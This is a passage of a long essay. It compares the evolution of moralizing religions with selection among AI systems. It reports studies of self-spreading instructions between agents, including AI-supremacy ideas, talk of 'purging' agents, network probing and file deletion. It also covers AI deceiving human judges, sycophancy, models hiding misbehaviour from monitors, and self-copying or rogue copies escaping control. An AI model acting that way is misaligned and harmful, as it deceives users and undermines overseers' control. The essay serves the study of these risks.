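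Of the other 18 questions, the one about state support made the most difference to these figures. The share of punishing gods who do not watch rises from 16% for all religions to 23% for those with state support. Poulsen and DeDeo give the example of ancient Ugarit, in Syria. People there could bring an offence before a god much as they would bring a case before an official, so in the deterrence formula society supplied the chance of detection and the god supplied the penalty.

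The substitution is only partial, since more than three quarters of the punishing gods with state support still watch. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers picked out the most influential of 18 questions, which tends to exaggerate effects. The figures for state-supported religions add up to 1.011 rather than 1, so small differences between them mean little. The model also can't show whether state support or less watchful gods came first. States may have reduced the need for watchful gods, or rulers may have preferred to sponsor gods who left the watching to them.

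Norenzayan and colleagues expect this kind of substitution. They argue that courts, police and enforceable contracts have taken over religion's earlier role in encouraging cooperation, which is why Scandinavian countries can be among the world's most cooperative and least religious. In one set of experiments they cite, followers of Christianity or Islam treated strangers more fairly than followers of local religions did, but the difference disappeared when a third player could punish unfairness.

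If gods and governments can replace each other, the historical test is harder to interpret. Belief in a punishing god might have helped a state with weak courts and done nothing for a state with strong ones. An analysis that averages over both could find little effect even if the belief helped states with weak courts a great deal. Researchers would have to compare states with similar courts and different gods, but for most of history nobody knows how well the courts worked.

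### Cause, support or company

The claim that moralizing gods caused societies to grow large has the least support. The earliest known case, in Egypt, comes from a kingdom that already existed, and in the improved Seshat analyses, societies grew first in most regions. The main evidence for the claim comes from Austronesia. Beliefs that nobody recorded could still overturn this conclusion, but a claim that depends on them is a weak basis for other predictions.

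The claim that moralizing gods helped to sustain large societies is more plausible, but harder to test. The natural test is to compare large societies that had such gods with those that did not, but hardly any large societies lacked them. Of the ten regions where Whitehouse and colleagues found no moralizing gods before colonial rule, only the one the Inca ruled passed the threshold of about a million people. The Inca Empire was short-lived, but it fell to Spanish conquerors, so its end is little evidence that large societies need moralizing gods to last. A moralizing religion might also help a state last without helping it expand. The Indian emperor Ashoka adopted Buddhism and gave up war after his conquest of Kalinga, and his empire never grew any larger.

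The first step in the argument from religion to AI requires only this second claim, or something close to it, that moralizing religion spread partly because it stabilized cooperation. The order of events does not refute that claim, but its support comes mostly from the modest effects in games and communes and the theory that war favoured cohesive states. Nobody has shown that empires with moralizing gods outlasted comparable empires without them.

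Turchin's results favour the third claim, that moralizing gods and large societies merely rose together, though they depend on indirect measures of war and an incomplete record of belief. Conquest can also spread a religion that didn't help the conquerors win. The Spanish brought Christianity to Peru along with horses and steel, and the Inca's descendants would have come to believe in hell whichever of the three had decided the war.

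## Beliefs that spread without helping the group

Conquest is only one way a religion can gain followers without making them more cooperative. People might also turn to moral gods because they have become richer, because they want their neighbours to behave, or because their rulers benefit from the belief. Missionaries and large families can spread a religion whether or not it helps its followers. If causes like these explain most of moralizing religion's spread, its success is little evidence that cooperation wins competitions.

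### Wealth first, morals afterwards

Between about 500 and 300 BC, similar teachings appeared in three distant parts of Eurasia. They included Buddhism and Jainism in the Ganges Valley, Daoism in China, and Stoicism and a changing Judaism in the eastern Mediterranean. These traditions put a new emphasis on self-discipline, and many had moral doctrines about a world beyond this one. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) argue that these traditions appeared when and where they did because people there had become richer.

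The researchers gathered data on many societies across Eurasia and modelled how likely a moralizing religion was to appear in each. Isegoria's *Moralizing Religions*, a blog post on the study, reports that one of the best predictors was "energy capture", the amount of energy people obtain from food, fuel and other sources. Energy capture predicted the timing of the new religions better than population or political complexity did.

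The proposed mechanism is psychological. If a sacrifice costs a person 1 today and brings back 3 in ten years, it is worth making only if she has better than a one in three chance of being alive to collect. Someone who expects famine and disease does better to take what she can get now. On this account, prosperity made people more patient and more interested in long-term cooperation, and after this moral change they adopted religions that praised self-control and fair dealing.

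Baumard objects to the Big Gods hypothesis on the grounds that some very successful empires, including the Roman and Aztec empires, had high gods with little interest in morality. If moral gods held large states together, these empires ought to have needed them. The objection depends heavily on what counts as a moral god. Baumard includes ancient Egypt among these empires, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues counted it as the earliest known case of moralizing religion.

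In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi suggests that Baumard and colleagues may have cause and effect backwards, and that religion could have made people richer by helping them cooperate. Evidence that wealth rose first would count against this, but the dates of early beliefs are as uncertain here as in the dispute over the Seshat databank. Three regions are also a small sample for working out what causes a religion.

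Turchin and colleagues' analysis gives the affluence theory some indirect support, since farm productivity was among the predictors of moralizing religion. But productive farms also feed armies, so this finding fits the researchers' own theory of war at least as well. Today the richest countries are the least religious. In a commentary quoted in Ancient Origins' *Wealth and Religion Tied through Time*, Banerjee and Bloom suggest that moralizing religion may need some wealth to appear and then decline as wealth grows further, though the affluence theory explains the rise better than the decline.

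### Preaching at the neighbours

Baumard also helped develop a newer theory that tries to explain both. In *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose that people promote belief in punishing gods because they want to control one another.

In the ten-player token game, each player gains 6 tokens when a free rider switches to giving all twenty of her tokens. Suppose another player can tell the free rider about a spirit who punishes stinginess. Telling the story takes effort worth 1 token, and he thinks it has a one in three chance of working. He tells it because his expected gain of 2 tokens exceeds the effort. He would do the same if the story had no effect, because his decision depends on how well he thinks it works. His own generosity doesn't affect the decision, so a free rider has as much reason as anyone to warn others about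 the spirit.

If everyone reasons this way, everyone preaches to everyone else. People who speak up for the god may also gain a reputation for protecting the common good. One difficulty for the Big Gods hypothesis is that believers end up poorer than cheats in the same group who don't fear the god. This account removes that difficulty because people who promote the belief expect to gain by it, so the belief can spread even if groups never compete.

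The theory still has to explain why anyone listens to such self-interested preaching. Fitouchi and Singh (2021) give several reasons. Supernatural punishment offers an explanation for misfortune, and it matches a common intuition that wrongdoers come to a bad end. People tend to take threats seriously because ignoring a real danger can be worse than heeding a false alarm. Professing the belief also lets people present themselves as trustworthy.

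Different balances of power should then produce different religions. People who are roughly equal and worry about being cheated would settle on gods who demand fairness from everybody, while people who can exploit others would promote gods who demand obedience and gifts. And if people think only believers behave well, they will treat belief itself as a moral duty.

Fitouchi and colleagues dispute the group-benefit view, citing evidence that moral gods are not confined to large societies and that belief in them may not strongly affect cooperation. A weak effect would be a serious problem for the Big Gods hypothesis but not for theirs, which holds that people keep such beliefs for as long as they think others need them in order to behave well, much as people keep performing rain magic while they think it brings rain.

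Both theories predict that religion will decline in countries with good courts and police. Norenzayan and colleagues think that those institutions took over religion's role, while Fitouchi and colleagues need only suppose that people stopped thinking religion was necessary. The theories would make different predictions about a country whose courts worked well but whose citizens still distrusted one another. Fitouchi and colleagues' mutual-policing theory predicts that people there would keep promoting belief in punishing gods.

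Both theories could be right. If preaching makes listeners even slightly more honest, as the coin games suggest it might, a group with many preachers will have an advantage over other groups. But if the policing theory is right, a moral creed's survival is much weaker evidence that the creed worked. Similarly, companies can fill an AI agent's instructions with moral rules because the rules reassure customers, whether or not they change what the agent does.

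### Gods who serve the chief

Rulers have a stronger interest than most people in controlling others, and more means of doing so. Some grim evidence for this comes from *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2016), which examined 93 Austronesian cultures and sorted them by how far children inherited their parents' wealth and status.

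| Social stratification | Cultures | Practised human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Moderate | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| High | 27 | 18 (67%) |

Priests or chiefs usually ordered the killings, and the victims were usually people of low status, such as slaves. Occasions included the funeral of a chief, the launch of a canoe and the breaking of a taboo. A chief who killed in a god's name could frighten his subjects while claiming that the god had required the killing.

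A table like this can't show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchies or whether strongly hierarchical societies sacrificed more people. The researchers therefore estimated the order in which the traits had changed, using the same family-tree method as the 2015 study of Austronesian gods. Their results suggest that human sacrifice made societies less likely to lose an existing hierarchy and more likely to develop rigid inherited classes. On this reading, the ritual lasted because it kept in power the people who performed it.

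The same doubts about the tree's assumptions apply to these results. A defender of the group-benefit view could also reply that hierarchy helps a large group organize its defence or farming, so even a cruel ritual might help the group win. The ritual would then succeed in competition between groups without making anyone more prosocial.

Human sacrifice also differs from moralizing religion. A god who punishes theft protects poor people as well as rich ones, and some moralizing religions threaten rulers with the same punishments as their subjects. A ruler who cared only about obedience would have little reason to encourage the belief that gods punish rulers too, though he might accept it if his subjects already held it or if it made his promises more credible. Rulers' interests therefore explain obedience to chiefs better than they explain fairness between strangers.

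### Converts, children and memorable gods

A religion lasts only if it replaces the members who die or leave. The number of successors that an average member leaves behind is

successors = children × share who stay + converts

The religion grows if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Cooperation can affect every term in the formula but isn't a term itself. The table shows three invented sects that each begin with 1,000 members and cooperate equally well.

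| Sect | Children per member | Share who stay | Converts per member | Successors per member | Members after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celibate | 0 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 78 |
| Active missionaries | 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2,488 |
| Large families | 3 | 80% | 0 | 2.4 | 79,626 |

The Shakers were a celibate sect that came to America from England in 1774. They held their property in common, worked hard and looked after one another. Their communities outlasted nearly all other American communes, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they had several thousand members. But because Shakers had no children, the sect could replace members who died only with converts or orphans it took in, and most of the orphans left when they grew up. When recruits became scarce, the sect shrank, and by the 2020s only one community remained, in Maine, with two or three members.

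Like the Shakers, the Hutterites hold their property in common, but they traditionally have very large families. Their communal colonies in North America have grown from about 400 people in the 1870s to roughly 50,000, with very few converts. Greater cooperation is unlikely to explain why they grew so much larger than the Shakers. In the Price equation, a group's fitness counts all its new members, whether born into the group or converted, so the Shakers' cooperation could not make up for a rule that left them without children.

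Christianity grew by conversion as well as by birth. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number rose by 40% a decade. There would then have been about 9 million by around 312, when the emperor Constantine began to support the religion, and about 34 million by 350, which Stark estimated was more than half the population of the Roman Empire. Christianity could therefore have grown this large at a steady rate, without mass conversions. But Stark chose the rate to fit rough estimates of the totals, so it doesn't explain what drove the growth. He also thought that Christians won converts partly by nursing the sick during epidemics, which is a form of cooperation, so missionary success can be hard to separate from benefit to the group.

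Some ideas may also spread because they are easy to remember. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, one of Baumard's co-authors on the affluence study, has argued that successful religious ideas break a few ordinary expectations and fit the rest. A man who can see through walls is easier to remember than one who breaks every rule of nature. A god who knows what people do in secret would have this advantage, and would also have information that listeners care about.

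Memorability alone can't explain why belief in a god spreads. People still find Zeus easy to remember, yet hardly anybody worships him, which Gervais and Henrich (2010) call *The Zeus Problem*. They argue that learners also need to see others act as if a god is real, through the credibility-enhancing displays discussed earlier. Poulsen and DeDeo's model also showed no drift towards watchful gods.

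### Ideas that pass between language models

Researchers can give an idea to one AI agent and record what happens to the others, whereas they can't rerun the history of a religion with one cause removed. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas that lead agents to pass them on. The researchers had a language model write and revise instructions that carried each idea, and they kept the versions that spread best, regardless of whether they helped the group.

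In one setting, six agents shared a software project. One of them began with the idea and could only send messages to the others, who also had programming tasks. Near the end of each trial, the software warned the other agents that it was about to erase their working context and gave them a last chance to record what mattered to them. Another model then read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning the agent clearly advocated the idea, counted as adoption.

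The researchers tried two ideas they considered benign, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. They also tried two harmful ones, the supremacy of a particular country and the supremacy of AI over people. The benign ideas spread widely. The whale idea led one group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to plan software for translating whale calls. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

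Both kinds of idea could distract agents from their team's assigned work. The harmful ideas also produced a crude group loyalty. Gemini agents that had adopted them often discussed converting or "purging" the agents that had not, and agents that were unaffected at first sometimes started these conversations. But seriously dangerous actions were rare. Agents went as far as probing the network outside their workspace in only one of twenty AI supremacy trials.

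The other setting was a chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then the software erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the files an agent had written. An agent that had adopted the idea then met a new agent. If the chance of passing the idea on at each meeting is *p*, it spreads exponentially when each adopter meets more than 1/*p* new agents. At 50%, for example, each adopter has to meet more than two.

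The researchers asked agents indirect questions to find out whether an idea kept its content. For instance, they asked an agent that might have adopted Chinese supremacy to help a user argue against a friend who thought China was superior. Some ideas remained largely intact for ten meetings, but others changed as agents put them into their own words. One about American dominance turned into a concern for the kind of computer the agents ran on. In another chain, the case for AI rights disappeared, leaving only a custom of recognizing the next agent as a fellow mind. The altered ideas kept spreading as readily as before.

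The agents inherited the habit of passing on the creed, but its moral content faded. This is a fairly pure case of transmission advantage. Someone who counted only adopters would wrongly conclude that the original creed was flourishing.

The chain also complicates the finding that harmful ideas spread less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread the harmful ideologies, but it did spread all four instructions that the researchers designed to make agents take a specific action. The actions ranged from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files, and the messages presented them as useful. The model's resistance therefore seems to depend on recognizing harm, and it gives much less protection when a harmful action looks like routine maintenance.

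More capable models were often more resistant, but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Agents with tasks were less likely to pass an idea on, mainly because the tasks distracted them. They were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the other agent as a contact on a social network.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas had by far the largest effect. It stopped the action instructions completely in the main tests, and some agents that had received the warning persuaded the sender to remove the idea from its own files. The researchers then made more than 150 attempts to develop instructions that could overcome the warning in Haiku, but none spread beyond a single meeting. None of the religions that people have tried to suppress was so easy to stop, though a more sophisticated attack might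 still overcome the warning.

The benign ideas succeeded because the models were already willing to accept them, probably as a result of their training. This resembles the affluence theory, in which people's motives change first and determine which creeds they find attractive. If training had given the models worse motives, the same process could have favoured worse ideas. The success of the benign ideas is not evidence that selection favours cooperation, because nobody copied the agents that worked best with their teammates, and an interest in whales did not help the software project.

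Many of the most contagious instructions in the experiment used mystical language about consciousness, memory and resonance. Most of this language was already about as common in the first drafts, before any selection, so much of it reflected the habits of the model that wrote them rather than selection. Still, removing it tended to make the ideas less contagious, especially the harmful ones. A feature shared by many successful religions could likewise come partly from selection and partly from the way people invent religions.

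### The lobster religion on Moltbook

In early 2026, AI agents appeared to found a religion without any researcher asking them to. Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. On 29 January, one account announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The church's followers called themselves Crustafarians.

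*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes religion on the site as emerging organically. Crustafarianism had five tenets and a lobster god, and it treated changes in an agent's consciousness as "molting", the shedding of a shell. It promised a kind of survival through backups of the file that defines an agent's personality. These concerns suit software better than people. The study does not establish whether the agents shared any beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training data. The religion was also small, with 153 forum posts and 51 subscribers out of more than 27,000 agents.

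Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, attributes Crustafarianism largely to human operators, based on the timing of posts. An agent acting on its own schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by its owner should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. An account that posts every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The account that founded Crustafarianism was in the irregular group.

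A security breach then took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. The share of posts mentioning the religion fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% after. Li concludes that people had been keeping the religion going.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. An agent might post irregularly because on some visits it finds nothing worth posting about. The religion's share of posts could also have fallen because posts on other subjects increased, and Li notes a surge of promotional posts after the restart. Li treats the comic, absurd tone of the founding announcement as a sign of human authorship, but a language model can easily write in that style.

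The shutdown was meant to confirm that timing reveals human control, but Li gives two conflicting accounts of which agents came back first. In one, it was agents under human influence, since 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the other, agents on regular schedules resumed before human operators returned, which is supposed to explain why they made up 48% of active accounts over the next few days. The two figures could both be correct because they cover different periods.

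Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously in *Let There Be Claws* that public records cannot show how much people prompted Crustafarianism. But other evidence suggests that people were heavily involved in the site as a whole. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, and activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook for ideas that spread from agent to agent. In nearly every case, a few accounts produced most of the posts, and the activity died out when they stopped. Crustafarianism was the one partial exception. A single account still drove most of it, but other agents took part more than in the other cases, and some continued for a while after that account slowed down. This may have happened because people read about the religion and told their agents to join. Other agents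 wrote fewer than ten of the posts that passed on the instructions for joining.

Joining required an agent to run a command that replaced its personality file and memory with the church's versions. An agent whose owner has kept a copy of the old files loses very little by doing this, whereas giving up one's memories would be an extraordinary sacrifice for a person. A disloyal agent can also run the command as easily as a loyal one. The command could put the owner's computer at risk, but none of these studies reports a continuing sacrifice that would have kept free riders out. Early members could also take one of a limited number of prophet seats, which gave them status in return for almost nothing.

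Nor did any of them test whether Crustafarians helped one another more than other agents did. Moltbook was a poor place for such cooperation to start. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of interacting pairs of agents had contact in both directions, and Price and colleagues put the figure at about 1% using a different measure. In the latter study, the typical account was active for only two and a half minutes, too short to build a reputation or return a favour.

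The agents also had little influence on one another's writing. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the agents barely adapted to those they interacted with or to how their posts were received, and that they developed no shared memory of which members were influential. A religion that changes conduct needs followers who learn from each other and remember who has kept the rules.

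The number of potential converts soon fell as well. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook until October. About 124,000 agents were active in its busiest week, soon after the launch, but by the autumn the weekly number had fallen by more than 90%. Agents don't have children, so the Crustafarians, like the Shakers, would have had to recruit all their new members from outside.

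## Are AI systems under natural selection?

People and programs copy AI agents all the time, some far more than others. Lewontin's three conditions for selection (variation, heredity and differential propagation) require little more than this. In the AI industry, copying happens on at least four levels, and different people or programs control it at each level.

| Level | What varies | What the copy inherits | Who decides what to copy |
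|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Rival models, and variants that people make by further training or by merging two models | Every number | The model's owner, or anyone at all if the owner has published the weights |
| Successive versions of a model | Designs, training data and training methods | Whatever the developer reuses | The developer, under pressure from customers, rivals and regulators |
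| System prompts (a model's standing instructions) and agent set-ups | Wording, tools, skills and stored memories | Text and code, sometimes with a model's revisions | Operators and users, automatic tests, and sometimes the agent |
| Personas and ideas | Content and manner of persuasion | Whatever the receiving agent writes down | The receiving agent, unless its owner steps in |

Copying a model's weights is quick and exact, so a company that needs more capacity loads the same file onto more machines. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Selection requires differences, and identical copies have none, so at this level it acts between rival models and their variants.

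A new version of an AI system usually has new weights, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts the reuse of successful designs, datasets and training environments as inheritance. So far, developers have decided what to build next. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, instead models AI systems that design their own descendants, with people deciding which descendants receive computing time.

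Researchers have already automated much of this for agent set-ups. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that do well on the tests are more likely to be picked for further rewriting. People supervise the spread of ideas least. In the mind virus experiments, the receiving agents decided what went into their memory files, and nobody ranked the agents on those decisions.

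AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions at every level. Farmed corn meets them too, yet it has not evolved to harm farmers. To predict which values will survive, we also need to know which traits selection favors.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that selection will reward the wrong things. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

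1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The case for the first premise is that competition leaves developers and users little choice. Suppose a firm closely checks its AI's work for months, finds no mistakes, and drops the checks to save money. Its rivals then have to do the same or charge more. If another firm replaces the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", its agent has more ways to make money. Hendrycks also sees a similar trend in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997, but the learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand.

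Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then more ready to mate. A gene for sparing the cubs would soon lose out. "Selfish" here means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

Hendrycks grants that selection sometimes produces altruism, but argues that each mechanism would leave people out. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and AIs may have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping those who carry the same information, and AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Selection between groups might favour groups made up entirely of AIs, if human members slowed the others down. Moral insight would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths,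 those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them.

None of this shows that AI systems would exploit one another. Hendrycks thinks it reasonable to expect reciprocity within a community of AIs, and an appendix explains that he often calls AIs selfish even when they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. Such a disposition is prosocial but parochial, so his conclusion is compatible with the inference from religion. AI agents could come to treat one another as fellow believers and people as unbelievers.

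His definition of selfishness is also broad. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. Selection for cheap labour would plausibly produce a lot of selfishness in this sense, but we could infer much less from it about whether an agent would lie to its owner or resist being switched off.

### Dogs, airlines and flattery

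The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. When he argues that selection shapes AI, he means any process that meets the three conditions. But his examples to show that selection produces selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

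Dogs vary, they inherit their traits, and some leave many more puppies than others, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. A dog that bites people may never breed. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. (House cats are a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates.) Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems are domesticated by this standard.

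The traits that domestication produces depend on what the breeders want, so domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection that AI systems undergo artificial rather than natural selection. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction is of little use. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always favor dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation.

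Boudry and Friederich's airline example supports a narrower claim than they need. A passenger wants a safe plane because she will be on it, but a ruthless negotiating agent will deceive people other than the firm that buys it. Customers' choices protect customers, and everyone else depends on laws and courts. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder than regulating nuclear reactors, because AI has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand it. They add the fair but not very comforting precedent of early plant breeders, who also knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

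An intelligent agent could also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answered that only an already selfish agent would do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They knew of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Harris's model suggests how selection could favor deceptive AI systems. Suppose human judges give more computing time to programs that seem better, and a program's score is its real usefulness plus its ability to mislead the judges. A program with 8 points of usefulness and none of deception scores 8. One with 7 points of usefulness and 3 of deception scores 10, so it leaves more descendants. This does not require the programs to have goals. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value the programs can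 reach under certain assumptions, including a limit on fitness and some chance that each AI will start a line of descendants like itself. If deception adds to fitness, selection then produces both usefulness and deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) likewise models how repeated alignment tests can establish deceptive beliefs in a population of AI models when a belief's test result differs from its real effect.

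Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for flattering human judges, but such tests, like the benchmarks discussed earlier, might not reward cooperation. The model leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't show how they would treat one another.

### Who would copy a selfish AI?

A simpler objection to Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfishness is that people don't want selfish assistants. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He asks for a model which assumes that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that people can use contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do when they can't watch their workers. In the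 standard theory, such a contract can get the best possible outcome from an agent that doesn't mind risk. It works only if the agent values the reward, and whether AI systems do is as uncertain as whether they mind a fine.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts, in line with Cowen's first assumption, that AI will become submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering, because people select it for usefulness. The danger is then that it will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, but he counts it among the traits that make selection dangerous. A flattering AI gets copied more while leaving its users worse off, so its effects are exploitative even if it never disobeys.

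Ramsey and Tao (2026) argue in *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* that the danger comes from something else. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, list them among researchers who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. Selection can do harm without making anything selfish. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues' market rewarded cheap answers, and the agents became less accurate.

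Lo and Zhao's model includes an assumption similar to Cowen's first. Some AI instances in a lineage use resources to help people, while others use everything they have to make copies. Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage, because a richer human population supports all AIs, including free riders that did nothing for it. But copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the instances that helped them.

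This can favour helping. Suppose an instance that helps people leaves one copy in a normal generation, and one that doesn't help leaves two. In every fourth generation, a fault strikes the whole lineage, and people restore only the helpers.

| Share of instances that help people | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Size after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
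| Half | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | 1.69 |
| All | × 1 | × 1 | 1 |

The mixed lineage does best because it grows in good times and helping people lets it survive bad ones. But if people can't tell helpers from the others and restore half of each, the lineage that helps nobody quadruples, while the mixed one still reaches only 1.69. With these numbers, selection favours some helping only if people restore helpers more than two and a half times as often as the others.

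AIs that can repair themselves need this insurance less, and as the AI population grows, each AI can end up with too little human help to matter. The people in the model also have a free-rider problem, because working out which AIs deserve restoring takes effort but everyone benefits from the result, so each person would rather leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helping, but not enough for humanity to survive. Their model gives a possible reason for AI to treat people well, but only if people stay useful, observant and organized.

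### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce, from ecosystem selection, in which the criteria arise from an open environment and nobody controls copying. Müller and colleagues warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

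In Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasitic programs evolved, followed by others that preyed on the parasites. None of them was intelligent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper, gives the rabies virus as another example, since it manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. Evolving AI might therefore become dangerous well before it matches human abilities.

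Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders can stay in charge. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, and people have relied on being more intelligent to keep control. Imperfect control also favours whatever gets around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a company finds and deletes 99 of 100 rogue copies, all later rogue copies descend from the one it missed.

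Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty for selfish conduct produces real compliance only if it is strong enough to discourage the conduct but not so strong that evasion becomes the better choice. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

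Boudry replied in PNAS that AI is "domesticated, not feral". His longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards ecosystem selection. He sees it as breeding because people provide its programming tests. He also notes that developers have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can act only on the board, while an agent with email and server access can act on the people supervising it.

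Some argue that AI would preserve itself even without selection, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent continues to exist. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the magazine version of Boudry's essay, describes this as the more common argument in the debate, but Boudry finds it less convincing than the Darwinian one.

Müller and colleagues objected that when developers publish a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and alter it, and some will select for engagement or for skill at attacking others. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even with thousands of people doing it. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan, and their varied tastes produced many kinds of dogs. But breeders with different purposes may all be susceptible to charm, so flattery could spread under all of them. Boudry compares selecting for engagement to designing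 addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from a human desire for profit. He and Müller's team seem to agree that there would be harm but disagree about whether evolution would be the cause.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong because breeders' evaluation of complex AI is "phenotypic", based on what a system visibly does. A rare but catastrophic fault may never appear in testing. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. This is a serious problem for breeders, but it isn't a sign of selfishness, since ordinary machines have rare faults too. The paper adds that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and by breaking into other computers. Evolution did not produce these abilities, but they could make ecosystem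 selection possible.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against grave harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that this appeal weakens their case. He grants that feral AI could be dangerous and finds its eventual arrival plausible, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

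Boudry's description fits weights and model versions well, because companies still decide which of their models to train and run. When weights are published, many more people make these decisions, some with malicious aims. The description hardly fits ideas that pass between agents, since perhaps nobody chose to spread them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking, for each deployment, whether the system can start new instances of itself, pass on its prompts or memories, alter them, benefit more from some variants than others, and reach outside computers or institutions. An agent that can do all of these could start a lineage even if its weights never change.

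### How selection on AI differs from selection on religions

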